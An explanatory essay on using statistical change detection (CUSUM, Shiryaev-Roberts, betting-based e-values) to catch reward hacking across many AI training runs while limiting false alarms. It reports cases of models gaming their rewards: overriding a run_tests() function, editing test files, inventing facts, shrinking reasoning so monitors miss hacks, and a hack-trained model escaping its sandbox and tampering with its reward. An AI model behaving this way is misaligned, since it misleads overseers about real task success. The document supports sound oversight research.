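# Controlling false alarms when monitoring many AI training runs for reward hacking

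## Training runs, monitors and the false-alarm problem

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. AI developers use automated monitors to catch it during training, and a large lab may have to watch hundreds of training runs, each on many metrics. With that many measurements, some will look alarming by chance even if every run is healthy. Staff who act on every false alarm will stop healthy runs and may lose trust in the monitors. If they raise the thresholds until the false alarms disappear, real reward hacking has longer to take hold. Factories have faced the same problem in monitoring production lines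 for about a century, and much of the relevant theory comes from that work.

### Steps, rollouts and a coding hack

A run is one training process for one model, and it advances in numbered steps. At each step, the model attempts tasks from one or more environments. An environment is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and each attempt at a task is a rollout. The algorithm scores the batch of rollouts, then updates the model once.

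Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in this way on programming problems. Each step used 256 rollouts (16 attempts at each of 16 problems), and a run lasted up to 400 steps. A solution earned 3.0 points for passing all the tests and 0.5 for being valid code. The problem text named run_tests() as the function that would evaluate the answer. If the model's answer defined its own run_tests(), that function replaced the real one. Some replacements did nothing, and others printed the test values without checking them, but both kinds could earn the full reward for a wrong solution. The model discovered this exploit without being prompted to cheat.

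A rare trick can spread because the training algorithm compares each attempt with the average of all attempts at the same problem. Suppose 15 of the 16 attempts at a hard problem compile but fail the tests, and one overwrites the tests. The honest failures earn 0.5 each and the hack earns 3.5, for an average of about 0.69. The hack is 2.81 points above average and each honest failure is 0.19 below it, so the update pushes the model firmly towards the hack.

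The damage from reward hacking may extend beyond the training tasks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports that it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to reward hacking. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. It misbehaved less before that training.

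### What a lab can measure

The most direct metric is the share of rollouts that hack at each step. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded it across 325 runs in *SimHack*. They could do this because they knew the loopholes in advance and had detectors for them. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the rollouts hack, which suits their goal of forecasting when hacking will dominate a run. That is much too late for an alarm, for which the relevant onset is the step at which hacking begins to rise.

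In an ordinary run, nobody knows the true share of rollouts that involve reward hacking, so the metric is the share that a monitor flags. A monitor is a classifier that evaluates one rollout at a time, and it flags those it classifies as looking like reward hacking. It is usually either a language model that reads the rollout or a probe, which is a small classifier that runs on the trained model's internal activations.

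Another sign is reward that rises while the quality of the work falls. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic task in which the model could edit both the problem file and the test file. They trained on the test result and withheld a second score, which checked each answer against the original problem. In runs where the model began hacking, the training reward climbed while the withheld score collapsed. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the average gap between the two kinds of reward at each step, and dates the onset of hacking only where the smoothed gap and a measure of shortcut behaviour have both passed a threshold.

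This check depends on choosing the right measure of quality. Wong and colleagues also trained the model to write short biographies, under a reward that gave double weight to detail. The model learned to invent facts. Its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 and its correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11, while the reward used in training nearly doubled. The unweighted sum of the scores, which the study used to measure performance, also rose, from 0.96 to 1.46. A lab that watched only the totals would have thought the run was successful, so it would have needed to track correctness separately.

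Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a lab can also count the rollouts in which the reasoning mentions cheating. A high count is much stronger evidence of hacking than a low count is of its absence. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that monitors that read the reasoning failed mostly by missing hacks. In some runs on coding tasks, the written reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left the monitor nothing to judge.

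Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey more general warning signs, including answer length, the size of the activations in the model's last layer, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. They consider KL divergence weak evidence because it treats every kind of movement alike, and a model can pick up a flattering tone while barely changing it. No metric on this list covers all hacks, so the natural response is to monitor many of them separately for each environment, but each added chart can produce false alarms.

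### Flags, alarms and halts

It is easy to run together three different judgments, each about a different thing:

| Judgment | What it is about | What a mistake looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | One rollout | The monitor marks an honest solution as a hack |
| Alarm | One stream: the values of one metric in one run, step by step | The lab declares a change for the worse when nothing has changed |
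| Halt | One run | The lab stops training that should have continued |

A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of honest rollouts does not raise false alarms at 5% of steps, because the false-alarm rate depends on how many rollouts each step contains and how far the count of flags must rise to count as a change. Halting a run can also be a mistake when the alarm is correct, since the hacking may come from a single faulty environment that staff could remove without stopping the run.

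A halt can be a pause, after which the run can resume from the same point, or a rollback, which discards recent training and resumes from an earlier saved copy of the model. Anthropic has done both. In its account, automated tools flagged environments, people reviewed the flags (sometimes dismissing correct ones as false positives), and rollbacks and freezes were separate decisions. Some flags need no alarm; one of the company's newer classifiers, for example, immediately blocks a suspicious action and ends the task.

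### Two hundred runs

A hypothetical lab has 200 training runs in progress at once. It tracks 25 metrics in each run and checks each of the resulting 5,000 streams once per step. Each step of a run produces 256 rollouts, 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks, as in the coding experiment above. The lab only counts its flags and does not feed them back into the reward, because doing so could teach the models to evade the monitor.

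The fleet size is an assumption, but a plausible one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, found that final training runs took a small share of research and development computing at each of the three AI companies it compared. Frontier companies have to spend heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site could complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs every month.

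The imaginary monitor flags 5% of honest rollouts (its false positive rate) and 85% of hacking ones (its sensitivity). Wong and colleagues also aimed for a 5% false positive rate when they set their thresholds, but their coding probe did considerably worse on the actual task than this monitor.

If a share *h* of rollouts hack, flags come from two sources, the hacks that the monitor catches and the honest rollouts that it gets wrong:

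flagged share = 0.85 × *h* + 0.05 × (1 − *h*) = 0.05 + 0.80 × *h*

This is an old formula for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models acting as judges. The formula gives these values for the example.

| Rollouts that hack | Rollouts flagged | Expected flags among 256 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 12.8 | none |
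| 1% | 5.8% | 14.8 | 15% |
| 5% | 9.0% | 23.0 | 47% |
| 20% | 21.0% | 53.8 | 81% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 115.2 | 94% |

When 1% of rollouts hack, only about 15% of flags are correct, even though the monitor catches 85% of hacks and flags only 5% of honest rollouts. This is because honest rollouts outnumber hacks by 99 to 1. Across the fleet, a step with no hacking produces about 2,560 flags. Nobody can read them all, so early hacking has to be detected from a change in the number of flags.

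The formula can also be solved for the share of rollouts that hack, *h* = (flagged share − 0.05) / 0.80. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this rearranged form to correct a judge's raw score. A flagged share of 9% then implies that 5% of rollouts hack. The correction depends on accurate estimates of both error rates. If the monitor's false positive rate rises from 5% to 6%, perhaps because the model has begun to write longer answers, a run with no hacking will appear to hack 1.25% of the time, and its chart of flags will look the same as if it really did.

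Chance variation is larger still. If the rollouts are independent, the number of flags in an honest step has a standard deviation of about 3.5 around its average of 12.8. Hacking at 1% adds two flags, which is too few to notice in a single step, while hacking at 5% adds ten. Real counts probably vary more than this, because a monitor that misreads one attempt at a task is likely to misread other attempts at it too.

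### Alarms with nothing wrong

Manufacturers traditionally use a three-sigma limit, where the operator reacts when a measurement is more than three standard deviations from its usual average. About 0.27% of measurements from a stable process cross such limits, according to Quality Digest, a trade publication on quality control. The figure assumes that the measurements follow a normal distribution, as SQC Online's *About Control Charts* notes, and it counts deviations in both directions. A lab that worries only about movement in the bad direction can use a one-sided limit, which halves the figure to 0.135%.

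For one stream that is a cautious rule, with a false alarm about once in 741 steps. For 5,000 streams it gives

5,000 × 0.00135 = 6.75 false alarms per step

with nothing wrong anywhere in the fleet. Over 400 steps that comes to 2,700. Any one run, with its 25 streams, has a false alarm about every 30 steps, so a lab that paused a run at each alarm would pause every run 13 or 14 times before it finished.

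The average of 6.75 false alarms per step holds whether or not the streams are independent, because averages add either way. If the streams are independent, the number of alarms at each step stays fairly close to that average. But metrics from the same run tend to move together, and runs may share environments, so in practice false alarms would come in clusters with quiet steps between them. Real hacking would also be expected to produce clusters of alarms.

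Flag counts produce somewhat more false alarms because they do not exactly follow a normal distribution. Three standard deviations above the mean of 12.8 is 23.3, so the alarm sounds at 24 flags. An honest run has about a 0.26% chance of reaching 24, nearly twice the chance under a normal distribution. If all 5,000 streams were such counts, the lab would see about 13 false alarms per step.

If one of the 200 runs starts to hack in 5% of its rollouts, its flag count has roughly a 45% chance of setting off the alarm at any given step. Even with the lower figure of 6.75 false alarms, only about one alarm in sixteen would come from that run. As with flags on individual rollouts, most alarms on runs would be wrong because nearly everything being monitored is healthy.

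The lab can raise the limit to reduce false alarms, but this increases detection delay, the number of steps between the onset of hacking and the alarm. If the alarm needs 32 flags rather than 24, false alarms across 5,000 such streams fall from about 13 per step to about one in every hundred steps. However, a single step then has an even chance of sounding the alarm only once about 9% of rollouts hack, up from about 5%. The higher limit seems worthwhile if hacking rises sharply within a few steps of its onset, but not if it stays near 3% for a long time.

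The number of false alarms the lab should tolerate also depends on how disruptive each response is. If an alarm only prompts someone to read twenty rollouts, a few false alarms a day may be acceptable. A pause leaves expensive hardware idle unless other work can use it, and a rollback discards training that may have been sound. The lab can therefore set different limits for different responses.

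## Theory for one metric in one run

Quickest change detection is the statistical problem of detecting a change soon after it happens while seldom raising a false alarm. In the simplest case, a single metric, such as the share of rollouts that a monitor flags at each step of a run, follows one distribution before the change and another afterward. The classical methods assume that the lab knows the first distribution and that it stays the same until the change, but many metrics drift during normal training.

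### Why an ordinary significance test fails

A significance test at the 5% level gives a false positive at most 5% of the time if the analyst chooses the sample size in advance and tests once. A lab that checks a run at every step tests hundreds of times. If it applies a fresh 5% test to each step's rollouts, a healthy run has more than a 50% chance of triggering a false alarm within 14 steps, and will trigger about 20 on average over 400 steps.

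The lab could instead test all the data gathered so far. Errors would still build up, but more slowly, because successive samples overlap. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated survey respondents who chose between political candidates at random, so no feature of a candidate had any effect. A 5% test, repeated after every 10 respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th, wrongly found an effect in about 35% of the simulations. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) reports that in online experiments, continuous checking can more than double the error rate by 10,000 samples, and that an experimenter who never stops checking is certain to get a false positive eventually.

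The certainty comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that even in healthy data, a running total will eventually stray from its expected value by more than any fixed number of standard deviations. For strict limits, this can take a very long time. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who estimated that an experimenter would have to sample for billions of years to be reasonably sure of reaching three standard deviations.

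Even with a stricter limit, old data dilute new data. Suppose a run has a flagged share of 5.8% for 300 steps, then 9.0% for ten steps. The flagged share over the whole run rises only to 5.9%, about 1.2 standard errors above the baseline, although the last ten steps alone are almost seven standard errors above it. "Anytime-valid" tests, such as the one Johari and colleagues built, keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5% however often the analyst looks. But if a test uses all the data since the start, the long healthy period still dilutes a recent rise, so a monitoring method needs some way to discard the older data.

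### Shewhart's limits and Wald's test

Walter Shewhart's control chart, which he developed at Bell Labs in the 1920s, uses only the latest measurement and raises an alarm when it crosses a fixed limit, such as the three-sigma limit. For a given rate of false alarms, this gives the best possible chance of catching a change at the step when it occurs (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*). The chart suits large, sudden jumps. A smaller change may produce many slightly high values in a row without any of them crossing the limit.

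Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, compares two hypotheses. After each observation, it divides the observation's probability under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. It adds the logarithm of this ratio, called the log-likelihood ratio, to a running sum and stops when the sum crosses an upper or a lower limit.

Suppose the monitor from the earlier example is watching a run in which 1% of rollouts already hack, and the lab wants to detect a rise to 5%. The flagged share would then go from 5.8% to 9.0%. Each flagged rollout adds ln(0.090/0.058) = 0.439 to the sum, and each unflagged rollout adds ln(0.910/0.942) = −0.035. For a step of 256 rollouts, the total is

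*z* = 0.474 × (number of flags) − 8.85

A step with 19 or more flags raises the sum, and a step with 18 or fewer lowers it.

If the observations are independent and identically distributed, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved this in 1948, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) recount in *Beyond boundaries*. However, the test assumes that a single hypothesis holds for the whole sequence. In the example, a healthy step lowers the sum by 1.81 on average, so a test with 5% error rates would usually declare the run healthy within two or three steps and stop. Without the lower limit, the test would continue, but after 100 healthy steps the sum would be about −181. Hacking at 5% adds 2.07 per step on average, so the sum would take about 87 steps to return to zero.

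### CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts

In 1954 E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, solved this by resetting the sum to zero whenever it would go negative. His cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, follows the recursion

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *z*ₙ), starting from *W*₀ = 0

and raises the alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *b*. It remembers only the evidence since the last reset, however long the run has been healthy.

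The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic uses the same evidence differently. If *L*ₙ is the likelihood ratio for step *n* (the exponential of *z*ₙ), then

*R*ₙ = (1 + *R*ₙ₋₁) × *L*ₙ, starting from *R*₀ = 0

CUSUM in effect measures the evidence from the past step where an onset is best supported by the data, while Shiryaev-Roberts adds up the evidence for every possible onset.

The table shows the CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts statistics over eight invented steps, with hacking at 5% from step 4 onward. The CUSUM threshold is 8.52 and the Shiryaev-Roberts threshold is 5,000.

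| Step | Flags | *z* | CUSUM | Shiryaev-Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | −2.21 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 13 | −2.69 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 24 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 15 |
| 5 | 21 | 1.10 | 3.63 | 49 |
| 6 | 26 | 3.47 | 7.11 | 1,600 |
| 7 | 19 | 0.16 | 7.26 | 1,900 |
| 8 | 23 | 2.05 | 9.32 (alarm) | 14,600 (alarm) |

Both raise the alarm on the fifth step of hacking. A three-sigma limit for this baseline is 27 flags, which no step reaches.

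### How the threshold limits false alarms

The average run length is the expected number of steps before a false alarm when nothing has changed. A CUSUM threshold of *b* guarantees an average run length of at least *e*ᵇ. The threshold of 8.52 in the table is the natural logarithm of 5,000, so it guarantees an average run length of at least 5,000 steps.

Gary Lorden's proof, which Bartroff and Tartakovsky set out, treats CUSUM as a series of Wald tests with no lower limit. A new test starts at every step, and the alarm sounds when any of them reaches *b*. In healthy data, a single test has at most an *e*⁻ᵇ chance of ever reaching *b*. Lorden showed that the whole series therefore takes at least *e*ᵇ steps on average to raise a false alarm. One of the tests starts exactly at the onset, so CUSUM takes no longer on average to raise the alarm than a single Wald test run by someone who knew when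 the onset was.

The proof of the Shiryaev-Roberts guarantee is even shorter. In healthy data the likelihood ratio averages one, so *R* grows by one per step on average. Its expected value when the alarm sounds therefore equals the expected number of steps so far. *R* has reached the threshold by then, so the expected number of steps is at least the threshold. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) uses the general form of this idea, the e-detector, which is a running measure of evidence whose expected value, if nothing has changed, is at most the expected time watched.

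Both guarantees are lower bounds on the average run length. The true average is longer because the statistics usually jump past their thresholds instead of landing exactly on them. A lab that wants a particular average run length can find the threshold by simulation.

The wait for a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so a monitor with an average run length of 5,000 steps has about an 8% chance of raising one during a healthy run of 400 steps. A lab watching thousands of streams would need a much higher threshold.

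### The smallest possible delay

Xie and colleagues use simulated data to show how a higher threshold delays detection. The average of the data rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, which is too small a change to see on a plot of the raw data. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the rise 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it gave a false alarm at observation 112.

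The general relationship depends on how much evidence each step supplies. The measure of this evidence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio when the data come from the changed distribution. For a flagged share that rises from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the divergence per rollout is

*I* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))

The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms. After the onset, the CUSUM rises by *I* per observation on average, and it has to climb to the logarithm of the desired average run length. The delay is therefore about

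ln(average run length) / *I*

In 1971 Lorden proved that, as the average run length grows, no method can do better than this. He measured worst-case delay, with the onset at the worst moment and after the most misleading healthy data. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure for any average run length. Both results assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change.

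For a rise in the flagged share from 5.8% to 9.0%, *I* is 0.0081 nats per rollout, or 2.07 per step of 256 rollouts. An average run length of 5,000 steps then costs

8.52 / 2.07 ≈ 4 steps of delay

A Shewhart chart needs a limit of 30 flags to have a similar average run length (about 4,500 steps). At 5% hacking, each step has only about an 8% chance of reaching 30, so the average delay is about 12 steps. The shift in this example is about 2.2 standard deviations, and CUSUM's advantage is larger for smaller shifts. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, the manual for a quality-control program, quotes a 1976 finding that a CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation detects it about four times as fast as a Shewhart chart.

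The delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, so extra protection against false alarms adds little delay when each step is informative. In the example, raising the average run length from 5,000 to 500,000 steps adds only 2.2 steps of delay. The right average run length depends on how serious false alarms and delays are.

### Early and late changes

CUSUM is optimal in the worst case, but other methods can detect a change faster when it starts later. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, compared CUSUM, Shiryaev-Roberts and two versions of Albert Shiryaev's Bayesian test on simulated, normally distributed data whose mean rose from 0 to 0.5 standard deviations. The Bayesian test calculates the probability that the change has already happened. One version assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance of a change at each observation, and the other a 1 in 50 chance.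 They set all four thresholds by simulation to give an average run length of 1,000.

Every method was slowest when the change came at the first observation, because its statistic was still at its starting value. CUSUM had the shortest delay in that case, but Shiryaev-Roberts and the Bayesian tests were faster for later changes. The worst-case delays of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts rose linearly with the logarithm of the average run length, at the rate the formula predicts.

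Reward hacking may begin at any point in a training run, so neither method has a decisive advantage. Their detection delays are also the same to a first approximation, and the amount of information in each step matters much more than the choice of method.

In practice, a detector may extract only part of that information. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the theory to language models that begin to make things up partway through an answer. With an average run length of 100 tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time), the formula gave a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors missed more than two-thirds of onsets and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch the rest. Itkin attributed most of the gap in delay to the detector's score, which captured less than a quarter of the information in the data. The invented passages lasted only about 11 tokens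 on average, so they often ended before a slow detector could raise an alarm. A detector has longer to catch hacking that persists in a training run, but the formula still gives only the minimum delay.

### Correlated rollouts

The four-step delay assumes that all 256 rollouts are independent, but the monitor's mistakes on the 16 attempts at any one task tend to be correlated. Survey researchers have the same problem when each respondent answers several questions. As *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* explains, treating all the answers as independent understates the uncertainty, so researchers treat each respondent as the independent unit.

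Suppose the flags on any two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.3. This inflates the variance of the flag count by a factor of

1 + (16 − 1) × 0.3 = 5.5

The 256 rollouts then carry about as much information as 47 independent ones. Information per step falls from 2.07 to about 0.38 nats, and the delay for an average run length of 5,000 rises from 4 steps to about 23. Both delays are first-order approximations because they ignore how far the sum overshoots the threshold. The correction for correlation is also approximate, since it treats clustered flags as a smaller independent sample. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, which a lab would replace with an estimate from its own healthy runs.

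A lab that ignores the correlation does not get both the four-step delay and the 5,000-step guarantee on false alarms, because the guarantee requires the correct likelihood ratio. According to Itkin, the average run length with an incorrect score grows as *e* to the power ω*b*, where ω depends on how the score behaves in healthy data and equals one for the correct ratio. Here the correlation cuts ω to roughly a fifth, so with the threshold still at 8.52, a healthy run would have a false alarm every few dozen steps. Dividing each step's *z* by 5.5 approximately restores the guarantee but results in the longer delay.

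More attempts at the same tasks would help little. Doubling the rollouts by making 32 attempts at each of the 16 tasks would give the lab the equivalent of only about 50 independent rollouts. Doubling the number of tasks instead would double the information. The correction covers only correlation within a step. If high counts tend to follow high counts, the lab needs a version of CUSUM that compares each step with a prediction based on the previous steps.

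### Small changes and slow rises

A CUSUM has to be designed for a change of a particular size. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the usual rule: subtract half the shift one wants to catch, so that the sum rises only when measurements are more than halfway to the new level. In the example, the halfway point is just under 19 flags, or hacking in about 2.9% of rollouts. If hacking doubles from 1% to 2% and stays there, the sum still tends to fall, and only a chance run of high counts will set off the alarm.

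The next table compares this CUSUM's delay with the minimum delay for three sizes of change, all from a baseline of 1% hacking. It assumes independent rollouts. The last column allows for chance variation, so its values are slightly higher than the simple formula gives, even for the change the CUSUM was designed to detect.

| Hacking after the change | Expected flags per step | Minimum delay | Delay of the CUSUM designed for 5% |
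|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.9 | 59 steps | about 300 steps |
| 3% | 18.9 | 15 steps | about 25 steps |
| 5% | 23.0 | 4 steps | about 5 steps |

One remedy is to run several CUSUMs in parallel, each designed for a different size of change, and to raise the alarm when any of them crosses its threshold. The thresholds have to be higher because each added CUSUM is another chance for a false alarm. Halme and Koivunen assign each CUSUM a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and raise its threshold by the logarithm of one over its weight. With three equally weighted CUSUMs, for 2%, 5% and 20% hacking, each threshold rises by ln 3, or 1.1. This adds about half a step to the delay at 5% hacking. At 2% it adds about eight steps to the minimum of 59, for a total still far below 300.

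When rollouts have a correlation of 0.3, even the best method takes about 325 steps to detect a rise in hacking from 1% to 2%, which is most of a 400-step run. A lab that needs to catch the rise sooner would have to sample more tasks or use a more accurate monitor.

Another remedy is a mixture, which averages the evidence over many possible sizes of change and compares the average with one threshold. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) proves that a mixture version of Shiryaev-Roberts can achieve the logarithmic delay even when the size of the change is unknown. The result applies to measurements that lie between fixed limits, such as a flagged share. If a lab treated each step's share as a single observation, correlation among the rollouts within a step would not invalidate the guarantee.

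Hacking may also rise gradually instead of jumping to a new level. CUSUM detects this better than a Shewhart chart because it accumulates small excesses, and Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes gradual shifts as its main use. But the early part of a slow rise adds little to the sum. If hacking climbs steadily from 1% to 5% of rollouts over 40 steps, the CUSUM designed to detect 5% tends to stay near zero for the first 19 steps, until hacking passes 2.9%. It reaches its threshold at about step 32, when hacking is at roughly 4.2%.

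*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extended the theory to changes that keep developing after the onset. The evidence per step is no longer constant, so the minimum delay is roughly the time the total divergence takes to reach the logarithm of the average run length. For the 40-step rise, that is about 26 steps, only six fewer than the ordinary CUSUM needs. Liang and colleagues also developed a CUSUM that searches for the onset within a recent window and estimates the unknown features of the change from the data, and they demonstrated it on pandemic monitoring.

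## Theory for metrics that drift during normal training

Control charts are designed for processes that stay the same when healthy, but a healthy training run is supposed to change. Reward rises as the model learns, answers may lengthen, and the lab may introduce harder tasks. A chart calibrated on the early steps flags these changes as faults. Suppose the average answer length starts at 400 tokens, varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 tokens, and grows by half a token per step through ordinary learning. After 60 steps, it will have drifted to the three-sigma limit of 430 tokens, and most later steps will raise an alarm.

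Flag counts can drift too. If longer answers push the monitor's false positive rate from 5% to 6.2%, the flagged share in the running example rises from 5.8% to 7.0% with no extra hacking. The CUSUM designed to detect 5% hacking then gives a false alarm about every 70 steps instead of every 5,000 or more.

### Baselines that follow the metric

The obvious remedy is to keep updating the baseline, for example by comparing the metric at each step with its average over the previous 20. Answer length then stays only about 5 tokens, or half a standard deviation, above its baseline, however long the run lasts.

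Comparing a metric with its recent average also hides slow hacking. Suppose hacking climbs steadily from 1% to 21% of rollouts over 400 steps. The flagged share ends at 21.8%, but at any given step it is only about 0.4 percentage points above its recent average. This adds one flag per step, while chance variation is about four flags or more. A CUSUM designed for a jump to 5% hacking would probably raise no alarm during the whole run.

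A sudden jump also disappears once it fills the 20-step window. The CUSUM needs only about 5 steps to detect the jump if rollouts are independent, but about 23 if attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.3, and by then the baseline has absorbed the change. A longer window would leave more time for detection but let more ordinary drift through. No window length works in every case, because hacking can grow as slowly as legitimate learning.

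### Residuals, matched runs and replays

A lab could instead model normal training, for example by predicting the flagged share from answer length and task difficulty, and chart the residuals, the differences between the observed values and the model's predictions. Small errors in such a model can add up. If answers grow by 0.6 tokens per step and the model predicts 0.5, the residual reaches three standard deviations after 300 steps. The model can also hide hacking. If hacked answers are longer and the model predicts more flags for longer answers, it will predict the extra flags that hacking causes, and they won't show up in the residuals.

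Comparing a run with a matched run, which trains on the same tasks with a different random seed, requires no predictions. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes detectors for pairs of streams that assume only that both have the same distribution before the change, and that distribution may drift. However, two healthy runs rarely match exactly. One may learn to solve a type of task 30 steps before the other, and a sensitive test will detect the difference. Both runs may also start exploiting the same flaw in an environment at about the same time, which leaves little difference to detect. The comparison also adds the second run's chance variation to the first's, which halves the information per step and so doubles the delay. Averaging four matched runs would cut the added delay to about a quarter of that.

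The lab could also have a frozen reference copy of the model attempt the same tasks at each step. If harder tasks cause more false flags, both copies will show the increase. But the frozen copy does not learn, so its answers stay short while the trained model's answers lengthen. Regularly replacing it with a newer copy would create another moving baseline, which would also miss hacking that develops slowly.

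A lab can also replay the chart on past runs it believes were clean, and set the threshold from the highest value the chart reached in each. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) attributes a method of this kind to Ding and colleagues. The method assumes that a clean new run is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that any ordering of the runs is equally likely. With *m* past runs, a clean new run has at most a 1 in *m* + 1 chance of peaking higher than all of them. Setting the threshold at the highest past peak therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the lab has 19 clean runs, but a 0.1% limit requires 999.

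Replays handle drift well when the lab trains similar models in similar ways. A new environment or a larger model makes the new run no longer exchangeable with the replayed ones. The guarantee also doesn't extend past the length of the replayed runs. Undetected hacking in a single past run can raise the threshold for every later one. Even when the past runs are clean, a metric that normally climbs peaks late in training, so a single threshold based on those peaks is too high to catch early hacking.

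### A ceiling on the flagged share

All these methods look for a departure from normal training. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that a warning system for deployed models should ignore benign changes and respond only when performance becomes significantly worse. A lab can apply this to training by choosing a maximum acceptable flagged share, such as 5.8%, and testing whether the run exceeds it.

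The null hypothesis, which the test tries to refute, is then that the expected flagged share at every step is at most 5.8%, given everything that has happened before that step. The expected share can drift or jump without violating this hypothesis, as long as it never exceeds 5.8%.

Shin and colleagues demonstrated this kind of test on eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. Their null hypothesis was that the team's chance of winning each game, given its past results, could vary with injuries and form but was never above 49%. They set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, more than 12 seasons. The evidence stayed roughly level through four seasons, despite some months with win rates above 49%. The alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned. A conventional chart would have needed a model of the team's normal results,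 but these varied too much from season to season to build one.

### Betting against the ceiling

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build tests of this type from a gambling game. In the lab's version, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets at each step that the flagged share, *X*, will exceed 5.8%. The gambler chooses the size of the bet, λ, before seeing the step's results. The step then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

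1 + λ(*X* − 0.058)

The bet must lie between 0 and 1/0.058, or about 17.2, so that the multiplier is never negative. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of *X* is at most 0.058, so the expected multiplier is at most one and no betting strategy can make money on average.

An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis is true. Each multiplier is therefore an e-value, as Ramdas and Wang (2024) show in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*. The gambler's wealth, the product of the multipliers so far, is an e-process. If the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most one whenever the gambler stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the data. Large wealth is evidence against the ceiling because it would rarely arise if the ceiling held.

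The game uses only the expected value of the flag count, not its full distribution, so correlation among rollouts within a step is not a problem.

A proof published by Jean Ville in 1939 turns this into a limit on false alarms. Suppose the gambler stops betting on reaching *b* units. Since no bet has a positive expected gain, the gambler's expected wealth after any number of steps, *n*, is still at most one. If the gambler has reached *b* by then, the wealth is at least *b*, and otherwise it is at least zero. Therefore

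*b* × P(wealth reaches *b* by step *n*) ≤ expected wealth ≤ 1

so the probability is at most 1/*b*. This holds for every *n*, so the chance of ever reaching *b* is also at most 1/*b*. That result is Ville's inequality. An alarm at 20 units has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding in a run that respects the ceiling, however often the lab checks.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the inequality as "quite tight" in practice when the game is exactly fair. A healthy run will usually be below the ceiling, which makes the game unfavourable and false alarms rarer than the limit allows. De la Peña and colleagues show how to calculate this slack and use it to lower the threshold. But here the lower threshold would have to work for every healthy pattern the ceiling allows, including a run that stays at exactly 5.8%.

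### Restarting at every step

The gambler loses most of their wealth over a long healthy period, which also slows Wald's test. After 100 steps at a true flagged share of 5.0%, a gambler with λ = 10 has an expected wealth of about 0.0002 units and would need more than 30 steps of 5% hacking to recover the original unit.

The solution is to let a new gambler start with one unit at every step and add up all their fortunes. If *L*ₙ is the multiplier for step *n*, the total is

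*M*ₙ = (1 + *M*ₙ₋₁) × *L*ₙ, starting from *M*₀ = 0

The gamblers' total wealth has the same form as the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, with the betting multiplier in place of the likelihood ratio. Under the null hypothesis, each gambler's expected wealth is at most one, so the expected total is at most the number of steps watched, which makes the total an e-detector.

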